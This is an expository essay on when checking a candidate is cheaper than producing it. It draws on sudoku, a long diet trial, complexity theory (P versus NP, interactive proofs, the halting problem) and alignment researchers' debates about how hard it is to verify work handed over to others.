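# Evaluating ideas and generating them: when checking is cheaper, and when it is not

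## What it means for checking to be easier than producing

Many people believe that judging an idea is easier than producing one, which is true of some tasks but badly wrong for others. A reader can follow a proof she could never have found, and a buyer can like a chair he could not have built. Whether the belief holds matters whenever one person hands work to another and then has to decide whether to accept the result.

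A sudoku is easier to check than to solve. The solver gets a nine-by-nine grid with some digits already in place, and has to fill in the rest so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. A hard one can take an hour of trial and error. Checking a completed grid takes about a minute and requires no solving technique. The checker only has to confirm that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains all nine digits, and that the original clues are unchanged.

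In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Wei contrasts sudoku with an invented diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes seconds to state but would take years to test. Real diets also take years to test. In the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, researchers tested a diet that is just as easy to state: get 20% of your calories from fat, and eat more vegetables, fruit and grains. Between 1993 and 1998 they randomly assigned 48,835 postmenopausal women either to that diet, with 18 group sessions in the first year and quarterly ones afterwards, or to their usual food. *Weight loss, diet composition and breast cancer incidence and outcome* reports that after a median of 8.5 years, the rate of new breast cancers was 8% lower in the diet group, a difference small enough that chance could explain it. *Dietary Fats and Chronic Noncommunicable Diseases*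 reports no difference in coronary disease or stroke after about eight years. Deaths from breast cancer were significantly lower in the diet group, but according to *Long-Term Randomized Controlled Trials of Diet Intervention Reports*, that result came at a median follow-up of 19.6 years.

### Generation, evaluation, verification

*Generation* is producing a candidate, such as an idea, a design, a proof, a program or a plan. *Evaluation* is judging, however accurately, how good a candidate is. *Verification* is the strict case of evaluation, in which the judge settles whether the candidate meets a stated standard. A *specification* is an explicit statement of what a candidate must do to count as good. The complete specification for Sudoku fits in one sentence, but "a healthy diet" has no specification until somebody chooses the diseases, the people and the number of years to consider. The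 choice of disease matters because the low-fat diet had no detectable effect on heart disease but apparently reduced deaths from breast cancer.

*Advance evaluation* is judging an idea before anyone has built or tried it. For example, a nutritionist might read about the low-fat diet and predict that it will do little for the heart. Her prediction takes a few minutes, whereas the trial took decades, but she may be wrong, and how often such predictions are right has to be measured. Whether the diet is harder to check than to invent therefore depends on whether checking means predicting its effect or establishing it by trial.

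Aristotle and Plato both compare a guest's judgment of a meal with the cook's, but at different stages. In *Politics*, Aristotle argues that the maker is not always the best judge of the product. The master of a house judges it better than the builder, the pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates says that while a banquet is still being prepared, the cook's opinion about how much pleasure the food will give is worth more than that of a guest with no training in cookery. The two passages are compatible because Socrates expressly sets aside the question of what is already pleasant to someone. Aristotle's guest can judge the food from having eaten it, while Plato's guest has to predict how pleasant it will be, and the cook knows more of what that prediction requires.

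### Less time, less skill, less information

"Easier" can mean that checking takes less time or computation than producing, less skill, or less information about the world. Checking a completed sudoku takes a person much less time and skill than solving one, which may be why people seldom separate time from skill.

In the simplest cases, checking is easier because it takes less time. Cook, in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding them is practically impossible, while confirming a proposed pair takes a split second. Checking a proof in a specialised branch of mathematics also takes less time than producing it, but requires almost as much skill. A referee may check in a week what took the author two years, but a referee who doesn't know the field's methods can't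 check it at all.

Checking can take less skill than producing even when it doesn't take less time. Wei points out that fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay did. Much of that work calls for patience and a good library, and a person who could not have written the essay can do it. His other example is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though he says any layperson can quickly see that it works. That seems right for the parts of the specification that are visible on the screen, such as whether the photographs load, but a layperson can't see whether the site leaks passwords. Aristotle discusses a version of this problem. He reports the objection that only a physician can judge whether a physician has treated someone well, and answers in part that we also trust the judgement of an educated person who has studied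 medicine, and who therefore has less skill than a practitioner but a good deal more than someone with no training.

People tend to forget that checking can also be easier in the sense that it sometimes takes much less information. BrowseComp is a set of test questions for AI systems that search the web. Wei notes that answering one can mean going through hundreds of websites, whereas someone with a proposed answer can search directly for whether it fits. Checking the diet, by contrast, took more information than inventing it. Its inventor needed no data, but even the most skilled epidemiologist, with unlimited time at a desk, could not have checked it, because the necessary facts did not exist until thousands of women had lived through the years in question. A milder case comes up in the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay by John Wentworth, who works on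 AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want). Someone reading a paper that claims a certain protein governs inflammation during skull surgery can look for suspicious statistics or clumsily invented data. But he can't reliably tell whether the result is basically correct, however well he reads, because the paper doesn't contain enough information.

How much the gap matters also depends on who is doing the work. A person with a pencil takes far longer to solve an ordinary sudoku than to check a solution, but a computer program can solve one in a fraction of a second, so the gap makes almost no practical difference to someone with a laptop.

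### False passes and false rejections

A judge can err by approving a bad candidate (a *false pass*) or rejecting a good one (a *false rejection*). Any claim about how little effort checking takes needs to include the rates of both errors.

Wei gives the addition of two 900-digit numbers as an example of a task where checking saves nothing, since the checker has to do the sum again. The *cost ratio*, meaning the work of producing a candidate divided by the work of checking it at a stated error rate, is about 1. If the checker redoes only the last nine digits, he does a hundredth of the work, and the ratio rises to about 100. But he also misses a single wrong digit 99 times out of 100, if it is equally likely to be anywhere in the answer. The ratio rises only because the checker has accepted a higher error rate.

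In the extreme case, a judge approves everything. Checking takes her no effort, so the ratio of producing effort to checking effort is infinite, and she never rejects a good idea, but her verdicts are useless. A judge who rejects everything is just as useless, even though he is right about 90 proposals in 100 if only 10 are good. A judge who tosses a weighted coin, approving a share *p* of candidates whether they are good or bad, also does no checking. Her false pass rate (the share of bad candidates that get through) is *p* and her false rejection rate (the share of good candidates turned down) is 1 − *p*, so the two always add up to exactly 1. Anyone can achieve any such pair of rates without examining the candidates. Getting the sum below 1 takes time, skill or information, and usually takes more the closer the judge wants to come to zero. A commenter under another of Wentworth's essays,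 *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, makes the same point about tests for a disease, where it is trivial to avoid all false positives or all false negatives but hard to avoid both at once.

Elsewhere in that discussion, the participants argue over whether reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one. One side says it is, but only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem; if missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The other side answers that if putting an error into a paper carried a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write one either. The comparison is fair only if the standard goes up for both. Both remarks seem correct to me: a careful review may well take less work than writing an equally careful paper, and a perfect review may take more work than writing an ordinary paper.

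### Judging one, ranking several, finding no flaw

People use "checking" for at least three different jobs: deciding whether one candidate is good enough, ranking several candidates, and certifying that a candidate has no flaw of a given kind.

Ranking can be easier than judging, just as it is easier to see which of two planks is longer than to say how long either is. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) describes a system in which a language model writes a fixed number of answers to a school mathematics problem, a second model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. The second model is called a "verifier", but it evaluates answers rather than verifying them in the strict sense, because the highest-scoring answer may still be wrong. Some tasks, such as checking a filled-in sudoku, do not allow ranking because the answer is either right or wrong. In other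 tasks, ranking is the hard part. The discussion of Wentworth's essay on Christiano includes a shopper who wants the refrigerator that is best by his own long-term values. He can easily find one that keeps milk cold, but he has no idea how to write a test for the best one because he does not know his own values well enough to state them.

Certifying that something has no flaws is usually the most demanding job. A judge needs only one serious flaw to reject a candidate, and can often confirm it quickly if somebody else points it out, but certifying the candidate means ruling out flaws everywhere one could be. A completed sudoku has 27 groups to check, counting its rows, columns and boxes. For a large program, or a plan that other people will try to defeat, there may be no complete list of things to check. Cook describes the same difference in mathematics. One can show that a problem has a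 solution by presenting one, but to show that it has none, "how do you know whether you’ve looked hard enough?"

### The general claim, and the reply to it

The general claim is that evaluation is easier than generation for most tasks people care about. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* treats this almost as a premise, calling verification "a simpler task than generation". The essay *Generating vs Recognizing* defends it by observing that checking a proof is easier than finding one, and that group discussions often run short of ideas but never of people to criticise them. The second example is weaker support, because the essay also remarks that basically every plan has drawbacks. If so, someone who names a drawback has not separated good plans from bad ones, any more than a judge who rejects everything has.

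Better examples come from a commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, who says that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it, and that he can tell whether software is useful to him more easily than he could write it. Others make the claim only for particular fields. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Leike claims that evaluation is easier than generation in academic research, including alignment research. He grants that signing your name is much easier than working out whether a given scribble is your signature. An audience member objected that digital signatures go the other way, since anyone can verify one but only the holder of the secret key can make it.

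The reply is that people notice mostly the tasks they can check. Wentworth says that verification is easier than generation among problems for which verification is easy, which tells us little. One reason given in the discussion under his essay to expect this bias in daily life is that work that is easy to check is also the easiest to describe and to pay someone else for, so it is the work people see bought and sold. In his essay on Christiano, Wentworth expects that if he picked a random object in his house, such as a keyboard, a water bottle or the carpet, and researched it in depth, he would usually find it bad in ways he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. On that view, a buyer's sense of having judged well is poor evidence that he did, because he doesn't remember the flaws he missed as failures.

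The argument is good, but it can explain away too much. Wentworth presents the household goods as a prediction of his view, not a survey result, and concedes that testing it would take substantial resources. A commenter who had looked into popular products reports that most of what he learned was to their credit. He adds that a buyer with an hour to spend only needs to end up better off, not to find every possible improvement. The argument over software also raised a partial way around the problem of unseen failures, which is to look at fields where the truth comes out some other way. If a reviewer can't follow an expert's reasoning that a program has a security hole, the expert can still demonstrate it by breaking into the system.

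## Problems where checking is provably cheaper

For a few problems, mathematicians can prove that checking an answer takes fewer steps than finding one, because they can work out the minimum number of steps any method needs. Suppose a clerk has 1,000 name cards and can only compare two at a time. Confirming that the stack is in alphabetical order takes 999 comparisons, one for each neighbouring pair. Sorting a shuffled stack takes at least 8,530 in the worst case, more than 8.5 times as many, because the cards can be in 1,000! (1,000 × 999 × 998 and so on down to 1) different orders, and a comparison can't be sure of ruling out more than half of those still possible. The gap is much larger for a four-digit combination lock. Testing a combination takes one try, but finding the right one takes about 5,000 tries on average if a failed try reveals only that the combination was wrong.

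Both proofs limit what the solver can do. The clerk can only compare cards, and the thief can only turn the dials. The proof doesn't cover a thief who can hear the tumblers click. In most problems people care about, the solver can study the problem for shortcuts, and nobody knows how to rule out every shortcut. This is why P ≠ NP, the best-known claim that checking takes less computation than solving, is still a conjecture.

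### P, NP and certificates

A *decision problem* is a yes-or-no question about an input, such as "is this number composite?" (a product of two smaller whole numbers). Computer scientists count a method as fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as n² or n³. When *n* is 100, n³ is a million, while the exponential 2^n is about 10^30. *P* is the class of decision problems that a program can answer in polynomial time.

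*NP* is the class of decision problems whose "yes" answers a program can check in polynomial time when given a *certificate*, which is extra information supplied with the input. The program must accept at least one reasonably short certificate if the right answer is yes, and none if it is no. For example, 7 is a certificate that 91 is composite, since the program only has to divide 91 by 7. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the program can ignore the certificate and work out the answer itself. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

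Some certificates establish that nothing better exists. Cook notes that certain optimisation methods produce a certificate that their solution is the best possible, so that a phone could check what a powerful computer had found. Suppose a baker earns £3 on each cake and £2 on each loaf, has oven space for four items, and has sugar for two cakes. Two cakes and two loaves earn £10. To show that no plan earns more, take the oven limit twice and the sugar limit once:

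2 × (cakes + loaves) + cakes ≤ 2 × 4 + 2

The left side equals 3 × cakes + 2 × loaves, which is what the baker earns, and the right side is 10. The multipliers 2 and 1 are the certificate, and anyone can confirm it with simple arithmetic, without looking at any other plan.

### A satisfiability problem, small and large

The standard example of an NP problem is *satisfiability*. It asks whether some way of setting a list of variables to true or false meets every one of a list of conditions, called *clauses*. Suppose a host is deciding whether to invite Ann, Ben and Cara, under three clauses:

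- Ann comes, or Ben comes, or Cara comes.
- Ann stays away, or Cara comes. (Ann won't come without Cara.)
- Ben stays away, or Cara stays away. (They have quarrelled.)

Someone proposes inviting Ann and Cara but not Ben. The first clause holds because Ann comes, the second because Cara comes, and the third because Ben stays away. A host with no proposal has eight possible guest lists to search, of which three work: Ann with Cara, Ben alone, and Cara alone.

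With 100 possible guests and 400 clauses of up to three names each, checking a proposed list takes at most 1,200 look-ups. But there are 2^100 possible lists, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

Good programs don't test every possible list. Once Ann is on the list, for example, a program can drop every list without Cara. But the savings can be modest in the worst case. Vyas and Williams (2021) report that several well-known families of methods only reduce the number of steps from 2^n to 2^(n(1 − 1/O(k))), where *k* is the number of variables in a clause. They cut the exponent by a fraction that shrinks as the clauses get longer. Cutting it by a tenth would make a problem with 100 variables a thousand times faster to solve, but would still leave about 10^27 steps.

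Satisfiability matters beyond guest lists because it is *NP-complete*, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook (not the Cook mentioned above) and Leonid Levin independently found ways to translate any NP problem into a satisfiability problem. In outline, one writes the steps of the checking program as clauses and leaves the certificate as the unknown variables. Any setting that satisfies the clauses then gives a certificate that the checker would accept.

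Another NP-complete problem is finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to score correct routes above incorrect ones. It ranked them correctly in 99.3% of test pairs, but when they had it generate routes, none was correct for any network in the training or test sets. The experiment illustrates the gap between checking and generating but doesn't measure it, because they trained the model only to tell correct routes from incorrect ones, and an ordinary search program can easily find such routes in small networks.

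### Turning a checker into a generator

Anyone who can check candidates can also produce a good one by trying candidates until one passes. If the candidates come up at random, the expected number of tries is the number of possible candidates divided by the number of good ones, as Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. That is 8/3 for the three guests, two for "name an odd number", and 2^100 for the larger party if exactly one of its 2^100 lists works. The gap between checking and producing is therefore at most the work this search takes, which is small when good candidates are common. A cleverer search reduces the gap further.

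For satisfiability, a more powerful kind of check removes the need to search. Suppose the host has a fast procedure that takes any list of clauses and determines only whether some guest list satisfies them. She first runs it on her three clauses and learns that they can be satisfied. She adds the condition that Ann comes, and they still can be. She then adds that Ben comes, and they no longer can be, so Ben must stay away. With Ann coming and Ben away, she checks whether Cara can come, and the answer is yes. These four calls give her a complete guest list. With *n* guests the method takes *n* + 1 calls, so for 100 guests, 101 calls replace a search through 2^100 lists. Satisfiability is called *self-reducible* because fixing one variable leaves a smaller problem of the same kind.

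Checking a finished guest list is easy, but judging whether an unfinished one can still be completed is as hard as finding a complete one, to within a factor of about *n*. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that, even in very simple settings, an intractable problem can become tractable when a language model is paired with a checker that can tell whether the opening of an answer can be extended into one that meets the constraints. A supervisor who could always tell whether a half-finished project could still succeed would have much the same power, at least if she could list the possible next steps.

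### When the proof can take any form

How hard checking is also depends on what the checker receives. A commenter under *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* points out that P and NP classify problems, not particular forms of proof. Checking may well be harder than generating when the form of proof is fixed, but it cannot be harder if we may choose any form in which every true claim has a proof and no false claim does.

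Checking a claim never has to take more work than generating a proof of it. Suppose a program finds a proof whenever one exists and otherwise reports failure. A blank page can then serve as the new "proof" of every claim, because the checker can run the program and accept the claim if the program succeeds. This takes as much work as generating a proof did. In the dinner example, someone tells the host that a suitable guest list exists but offers no evidence, so she goes through the eight lists herself.

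This shows that the ratio need never fall below 1, but it saves no work. The commenter calls that part trivial and says the substantial claim is that, for some problems, checking is tractable with the right form of proof while generating is intractable with any form. The usual definition of a proof system rules out the blank page for hard problems. *Optimal Proof Systems for Complex Sets are Hard to Find* (2024) gives Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow's version, in which a proof system for a set is a polynomial-time function whose range is that set. In effect, the function reads a proof and returns the claim it proves. It must be fast and must return all the true claims and no others.

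The host also can't use the blank-page argument to check the guest list in her hand, which is often what a judge needs to do. She learns only whether a suitable list exists. If only one answer is correct, she can generate it and compare it with her list, as Chandak and colleagues point out. If several are correct, she can't conclude anything from a mismatch. This is one reason why it can be easy to write a program that halts but hard to tell whether a stranger's program does.

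### Questioning a more powerful prover

In an *interactive proof*, a checker with limited computing power can question a *prover* who has unlimited power and may be lying. Suppose a colour-blind checker holds two balls that the prover says are different colours. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or not at random, shows them again, and asks whether he swapped them. The prover can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but if they are the same she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

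A checker can use questions of this kind to settle claims that seem to have no short certificate. A working guest list shows that the clauses can be satisfied, but nobody knows a short certificate that always works for the claim that no list satisfies them, and most specialists believe there isn't one. The checker can still test the prover's claim about how many lists work, including the claim that none does.

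The method turns clauses into algebra. Write *a*, *b* and *c* for the three guests, with 1 for coming and 0 for staying away. The clause "Ann stays away, or Cara comes" becomes 1 − *a*(1 − *c*), which is 0 if Ann comes without Cara and 1 otherwise. The other two become 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*) and 1 − *bc*. The product of the three expressions is 1 for a guest list that works and 0 for one that doesn't, so adding it up over all eight lists gives the number that work, which is 3. The checker can confirm this total without doing the addition:

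1. He asks the prover to add up the product over the four combinations of *b* and *c*, leaving *a* as an unknown. The correct answer is 2 − *a*².
2. He substitutes 0 and 1 for *a*, gets 2 and 1, and confirms that they add up to 3.
3. He picks a random number for *a*, say 5. The formula gives −23, and the prover now has to defend the claim that the four remaining terms add up to −23 when *a* is 5.
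4. They do the same for *b* and then for *c*. When all three are numbers, the checker works out the product himself and compares it with the prover's last claim.

A prover who claims that four lists work can't send 2 − *a*², because its values at *a* = 0 and *a* = 1 add up to 3. She has to send a different formula, and two different quadratic formulas agree for at most two values of *a*. If the checker picks *a* at random from a million numbers, her chance of escaping that round without another false claim to defend is at most two in a million. Each round removes one unknown, until the checker can test the remaining claim himself.

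For the party of 100, the checker needs 100 rounds. If he does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime larger than 2^100, the chance that he accepts a false claim is below one in 10^25. An honest prover always passes, though it may have to do an enormous amount of computation.

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found this method for counting, and in 1990 Adi Shamir extended it to every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE contains all of NP and, most specialists believe, much more. One example is deciding which player can force a win in certain board games, where a certificate might have to list a reply to every possible line of play. Researchers already knew that interactive proofs can't settle problems outside PSPACE, so Shamir's result showed that *IP*,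 the class of problems they can settle, is exactly PSPACE.

### What remains unproven

Nobody has an accepted proof that P ≠ NP. A proof has to cover every possible method, including ones nobody has thought of, and attempts tend to fail at this step. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, reject one published attempt because it makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible methods for satisfiability.

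Even the size of the gap between finding and checking a solution is now in dispute. Many results rest on the *exponential time hypothesis*, which holds that satisfiability with up to three variables in each clause takes exponential time in the worst case. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that an internal AI model had refuted it. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, had accepted the proof, but outside specialists had not yet validated it. In a 2026 blog post, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson gives the claimed running time as roughly exp(n/√log n), where n is the number of variables. Trying every assignment takes about exp(0.69n) steps. Ignoring constants and using natural logarithms, the new method would reduce the coefficient from 0.69 to about 0.47 at 100 variables and 0.27 at a million.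 The number of steps would still be astronomical, and the result would not show that P = NP. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), Anthropic published its own refutation hours later and wrote in its paper that the result has no bearing on solving such problems in practice.

A claim pointing the other way appeared a month later. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that on 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP about how many additions and multiplications certain expressions require. Proving the counterpart doesn't prove P ≠ NP, though Aaronson reportedly said that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off. Anthropic stated in its documentation, as quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims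 Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, that no human mathematician had checked its proof.

A proof of P ≠ NP would also show only that every polynomial-time program fails on some satisfiability problems, not that those problems often come up in practice. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues that AI and other advances already provide most of the practical benefits that P = NP would bring, without breaking cryptography. A proof that P = NP might change little in practice, because a method that takes n^100 steps counts as polynomial but is too slow to use.

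All of these results also assume a complete specification. The host's three clauses are one, but if she wants a pleasant evening, they may be the wrong clauses, and checking a certificate won't reveal that. The same problem affects the claimed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. Stefan Szeider of the Vienna University of Technology told reporters that he expected the proof to survive review, but Tamindir reports that he also reminded them that people still have to check whether the statement proved in Lean is the one the paper claims.

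## Why checking can cost as much as producing, or more

The clerk who checks a stack of name cards knows what order they should be in, can see every card, and can assume that none is forged. Most people who judge other people's work lack at least one of these advantages. A shopper may not know what he wants, a program may have more possible inputs than anyone could test, and a seller may be hiding a fault. Each of these problems makes checking harder, and some make it harder than producing.

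### One counterexample refutes, but no single test confirms

Suppose a salesman has to drive round 20 towns and end where he began. A colleague hands him a route and claims that no shorter one exists. Anyone who finds a shorter route can refute the claim by adding up its 20 distances, but confirming it means ruling out about 60 quadrillion other routes. Good programs rule out most of them in bulk, but nobody knows a method that is always fast.

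The colleague may have found his route in a minute by always going to the nearest town he hadn't visited, then removing any places where the route crossed itself. This sometimes gives the shortest route, and proving that it is the shortest can take far longer than finding it. But the colleague didn't know it was the shortest either. If his job had been to find a route and be sure that no other route was shorter, his work would have included the check.

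A commenter under *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* similarly argues that listing everything with a certain property can't be easier than checking such a list, because the checker can always write a second list and compare the two. So when a claim covers every case, checking it takes more work than producing it only if whoever made it didn't have to be sure it was true.

The claim "this code has no security hole" covers every input anyone might send. Even a function that only adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. *Testing v. informal reasoning* discusses the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing is very good at showing that bugs are present but hopelessly inadequate for showing that they are absent. The essay rejects the conclusion some people draw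 from this remark, that reasoning informally about code matters more than testing it.

Testing does provide statistical evidence. If a program fails on one in every 1,000 inputs from its users, there is only about a 5% chance that 3,000 randomly chosen user inputs will all pass. A tester who sees 3,000 passes can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. But the tester has learned almost nothing about inputs that only an attacker would send.

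### The maker knows how the thing was built

Anyone who multiplies the primes 13 and 17 knows that the result, 221, is the product of exactly two primes. Someone who sees only 221 has to factor it to check this. That is quick for 221 but practically impossible for the product of two 1000-digit primes, unless the maker also provides the primes.

Another commenter under Wentworth's essay gives a stronger example, using a *cryptographic hash function*, which scrambles any input into a number from which nobody knows how to recover the input except by guessing. The maker picks a 40-digit prime and hashes it, which takes a fraction of a second. The checker receives the resulting number and has to decide whether it is the hash of a 40-digit prime. There are about 10^38 such primes, and he may have to hash all of them.

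These examples work because the maker chose her primes at random. If she had followed a simple recipe with no random choices, a checker who knew the recipe could repeat it and see whether he got the same result. If she tossed a coin 128 times along the way, he has 2^128 sequences of tosses to try. This is one of the easier obstacles to remove if the maker cooperates, because she can write down her choices and hand them over as a certificate.

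This fix is harder to apply to a handwritten signature. The signer knows she signed, but the bank clerk sees only ink, and she has nothing to give him that would prove it. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the signer has already published a key for checking them.

Wentworth's own example is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Writing one is trivial: it can print "hello" and stop. But no method can decide correctly, for every program, whether it halts. Alan Turing proved a version of this in 1936, and the argument is short:

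1. Suppose somebody has written a program called Checker, which takes any program and any input and always reports correctly whether that program halts on that input.
2. Write a second program, Contrary. It takes the text of a program and uses Checker to find out whether that program halts when its input is its own text. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs for ever. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.
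3. Run Contrary on its own text. If Checker's answer is that it halts, it runs for ever, and if the answer is that it doesn't, it halts. Checker is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

Despite the proof, an observer can sometimes confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. One program starts from 27 and repeatedly halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. It isn't obvious that the program will ever stop, since the number climbs as high as 9,232, but it reaches 1 after 111 steps. If it had still been running after a billion steps, the observer wouldn't have known whether to keep waiting.

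A program's author often has a much better reason to believe it will stop than having watched it run. Nobody could wait for a program to count to 2^100, but its author knows it will stop there because she wrote the instruction that stops it. A reader can see this too if the code is clear.

### The maker can keep to what she understands

A programmer can stick to the kinds of code she knows well, but a reviewer has to deal with whatever arrives, which may be an unfamiliar style, a clever trick, or 3,000 lines where 300 would have done. This is why many programmers would rather write a small program themselves than check a stranger's. Wentworth goes further, saying that it is easier to write secure software than to verify that a piece of software is secure. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agrees that this is true of arbitrary software, even when the software is in fact secure.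 But he adds that a buyer can get a lot of useful work from programmers who write code the buyer can check.

Engineers often avoid hard checking problems by limiting what people may submit. One participant in the discussion of *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* asked for a practical engineering problem whose solution is harder to verify than to generate. Another replied that engineers mostly design systems to avoid such problems. Most websites, for example, don't let visitors post comments in HTML, the code used for web pages, because HTML can do harm and it is hard to confirm that a given piece is safe. They accept plain text with a few simple marks for formatting such as bold type. If the reply is right, practical examples are rare partly because engineers avoid creating them.

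A checker can also reject anything he can't follow. *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* includes this reply to the argument from the halting problem: Turing's result rules out a program that correctly sorts all code into secure and insecure, but not one that either confirms the code is secure or reports that it can't. If it can't, the author has to change the code, even if it was already secure.

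A crude checker of this kind for halting would pass only programs with no loops and no functions that call themselves. It would never pass a program that runs forever, so its false pass rate would be zero. But it would reject a program that uses a loop to print the numbers from 1 to 10, along with nearly every program anyone wants to run. This shifts work from the checker to the makers, who have to rewrite good programs until the checker can handle them. Better checkers reject fewer good programs, though the reply describes building them as "fiendishly difficult" and progress as slow.

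Linux developers faced a practical version of this problem because the kernel, the core of the operating system, runs small programs that users supply, and one that never stopped could do serious damage. In *Halting problem*, a comment on a proposal to allow loops in these programs, farnz (2018) suggested that whoever submits a program could attach a proof that the kernel could easily check. The kernel could then accept unusual programs without analysing them from scratch.

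### Nobody has stated the standard

In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth says he couldn't write a test for the best refrigerator to buy, even if the test could include a perfect simulation of him. The simulation would show what he says he wants and what he chooses, but he thinks neither matches his long-term values. If an AI system gave him a proof that a particular refrigerator was best, he still couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were correct.

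Wentworth concludes that the problem is not in NP. Another commenter objects that it isn't a computational problem at all, because nobody has stated it exactly. Specialists believe that counting the guest lists that satisfy a host's clauses is harder than any problem in NP. Even so, checking every list and counting the ones that pass would work, although it would take far too long for a large party. Nobody can describe any method, however slow, for choosing Wentworth's refrigerator. If he could write down a formula that scored refrigerators by his values, the problem would become easy, because he could score all 40 models in the shop and buy the one with the highest score.

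The objection is correct, and it affects what would help. A faster computer or a better certificate might help the host, but neither would help Wentworth until he worked out what he wanted. But his practical point holds, since he still can't check the refrigerator.

Without a standard, checking is no longer easier than producing, though this alone doesn't make it harder. Both the maker and the judge have to work out what is wanted, which is most of the job. An engineer designing the best refrigerator for Wentworth would need to know Wentworth's values as much as Wentworth would to judge it. Wentworth makes a similar point about software he might order from a contractor. Tools exist for proving that code meets a specification, but he thinks writing the specification takes at least as much work as writing the code.

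More often, the judge knows part of the standard. When Wentworth complained about household goods, another commenter replied that he could easily tell whether a chair was comfortable, although he couldn't make one. Wentworth answered that he had often sat at a desk until his neck hurt, and only then worked out that the chair and screen had kept it at a bad angle. The chair had felt comfortable at first, and he hadn't known to check the angle. Both are right, because a buyer can easily check that a chair holds him up, which is most of what he wants, but he will probably miss some things he would care about if he knew about them.

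### A failed product doesn't show who failed

Wentworth also describes a company where 100 workers each build one part of an expensive product. The product works only if every part works, and the company can't afford to keep building and testing complete copies. One worker makes a backup connector as well as he can. After the product launches and fails, he still doesn't know whether his connector was faulty, and finding out which parts failed would be a large project of its own.

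The manager learns little about any one worker from the product's failure. Suppose each worker independently has a 1% chance of making a faulty part. The chance that all 100 parts are good is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the product fails about 63% of the time. Given a failure, the chance that a particular worker's part was faulty is 0.01 divided by 0.63, or about 1.6%, up from 1% before the launch, so a manager who blamed the connector would almost certainly be wrong.

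A success would have told him much more. If the product works only when every part does, one successful launch shows that all 100 workers did their jobs. The launch is therefore a good check on the whole product. It is also a good check on each part if it succeeds, but a very poor one if it fails.

Repeated tests would help. Suppose exactly one part is faulty and the company has a good spare for each. It can replace half of the parts and run the product again. If the product now works, the faulty part was among those it replaced, and otherwise it is among the rest. Each test halves the number of parts that could be faulty, so seven tests are enough to find the faulty one among 100. In Wentworth's example the company gets only one launch, so its investigators have to take the wreckage apart instead. That could easily take longer than making the connector did.

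### Somebody wants the checker to be wrong

An honest programmer's bugs tend to be in the code that is hardest to write, which helps a reviewer decide where to look. Suppose a reviewer has time to read only 50 of a program's 1,000 functions, and the 50 most complicated contain half of all the accidental bugs. If he reads those 50 well, he can catch that half. But a programmer who wants to plant a flaw, and knows how the reviewer chooses, will put it in one of the other 950 functions, where the reviewer won't find it. If the reviewer picks 50 functions at random instead, he has a 5% chance of reading the one with the planted flaw, but he catches only about 5% of the accidental bugs.

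An attacker can concentrate on hiding one flaw in one place, while a defender has to check every place it could be. Christiano thinks this explains nearly all the cases where checking is hard. That is too broad, since nobody was deceiving the salesman or the worker who made the connector, but the explanation fits security well.

Deception also makes the other difficulties worse. A dishonest maker won't hand over her notes, and she has no reason to write in a style the reviewer knows. She can also defeat random testing with a program that works correctly unless it receives one particular 128-bit number. Such a program will almost certainly pass 3,000 random tests, or even a trillion.

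The checker's one advantage is that he needs only one counterexample. Someone who falsifies a company's accounts has to make every invoice, bank statement and delivery note agree, but an investigator can catch her by finding one forged invoice. This may be why people often detect fraud so easily. Wentworth replies that catching fraud is easier than committing it only if nobody expects investigators to catch most of it.

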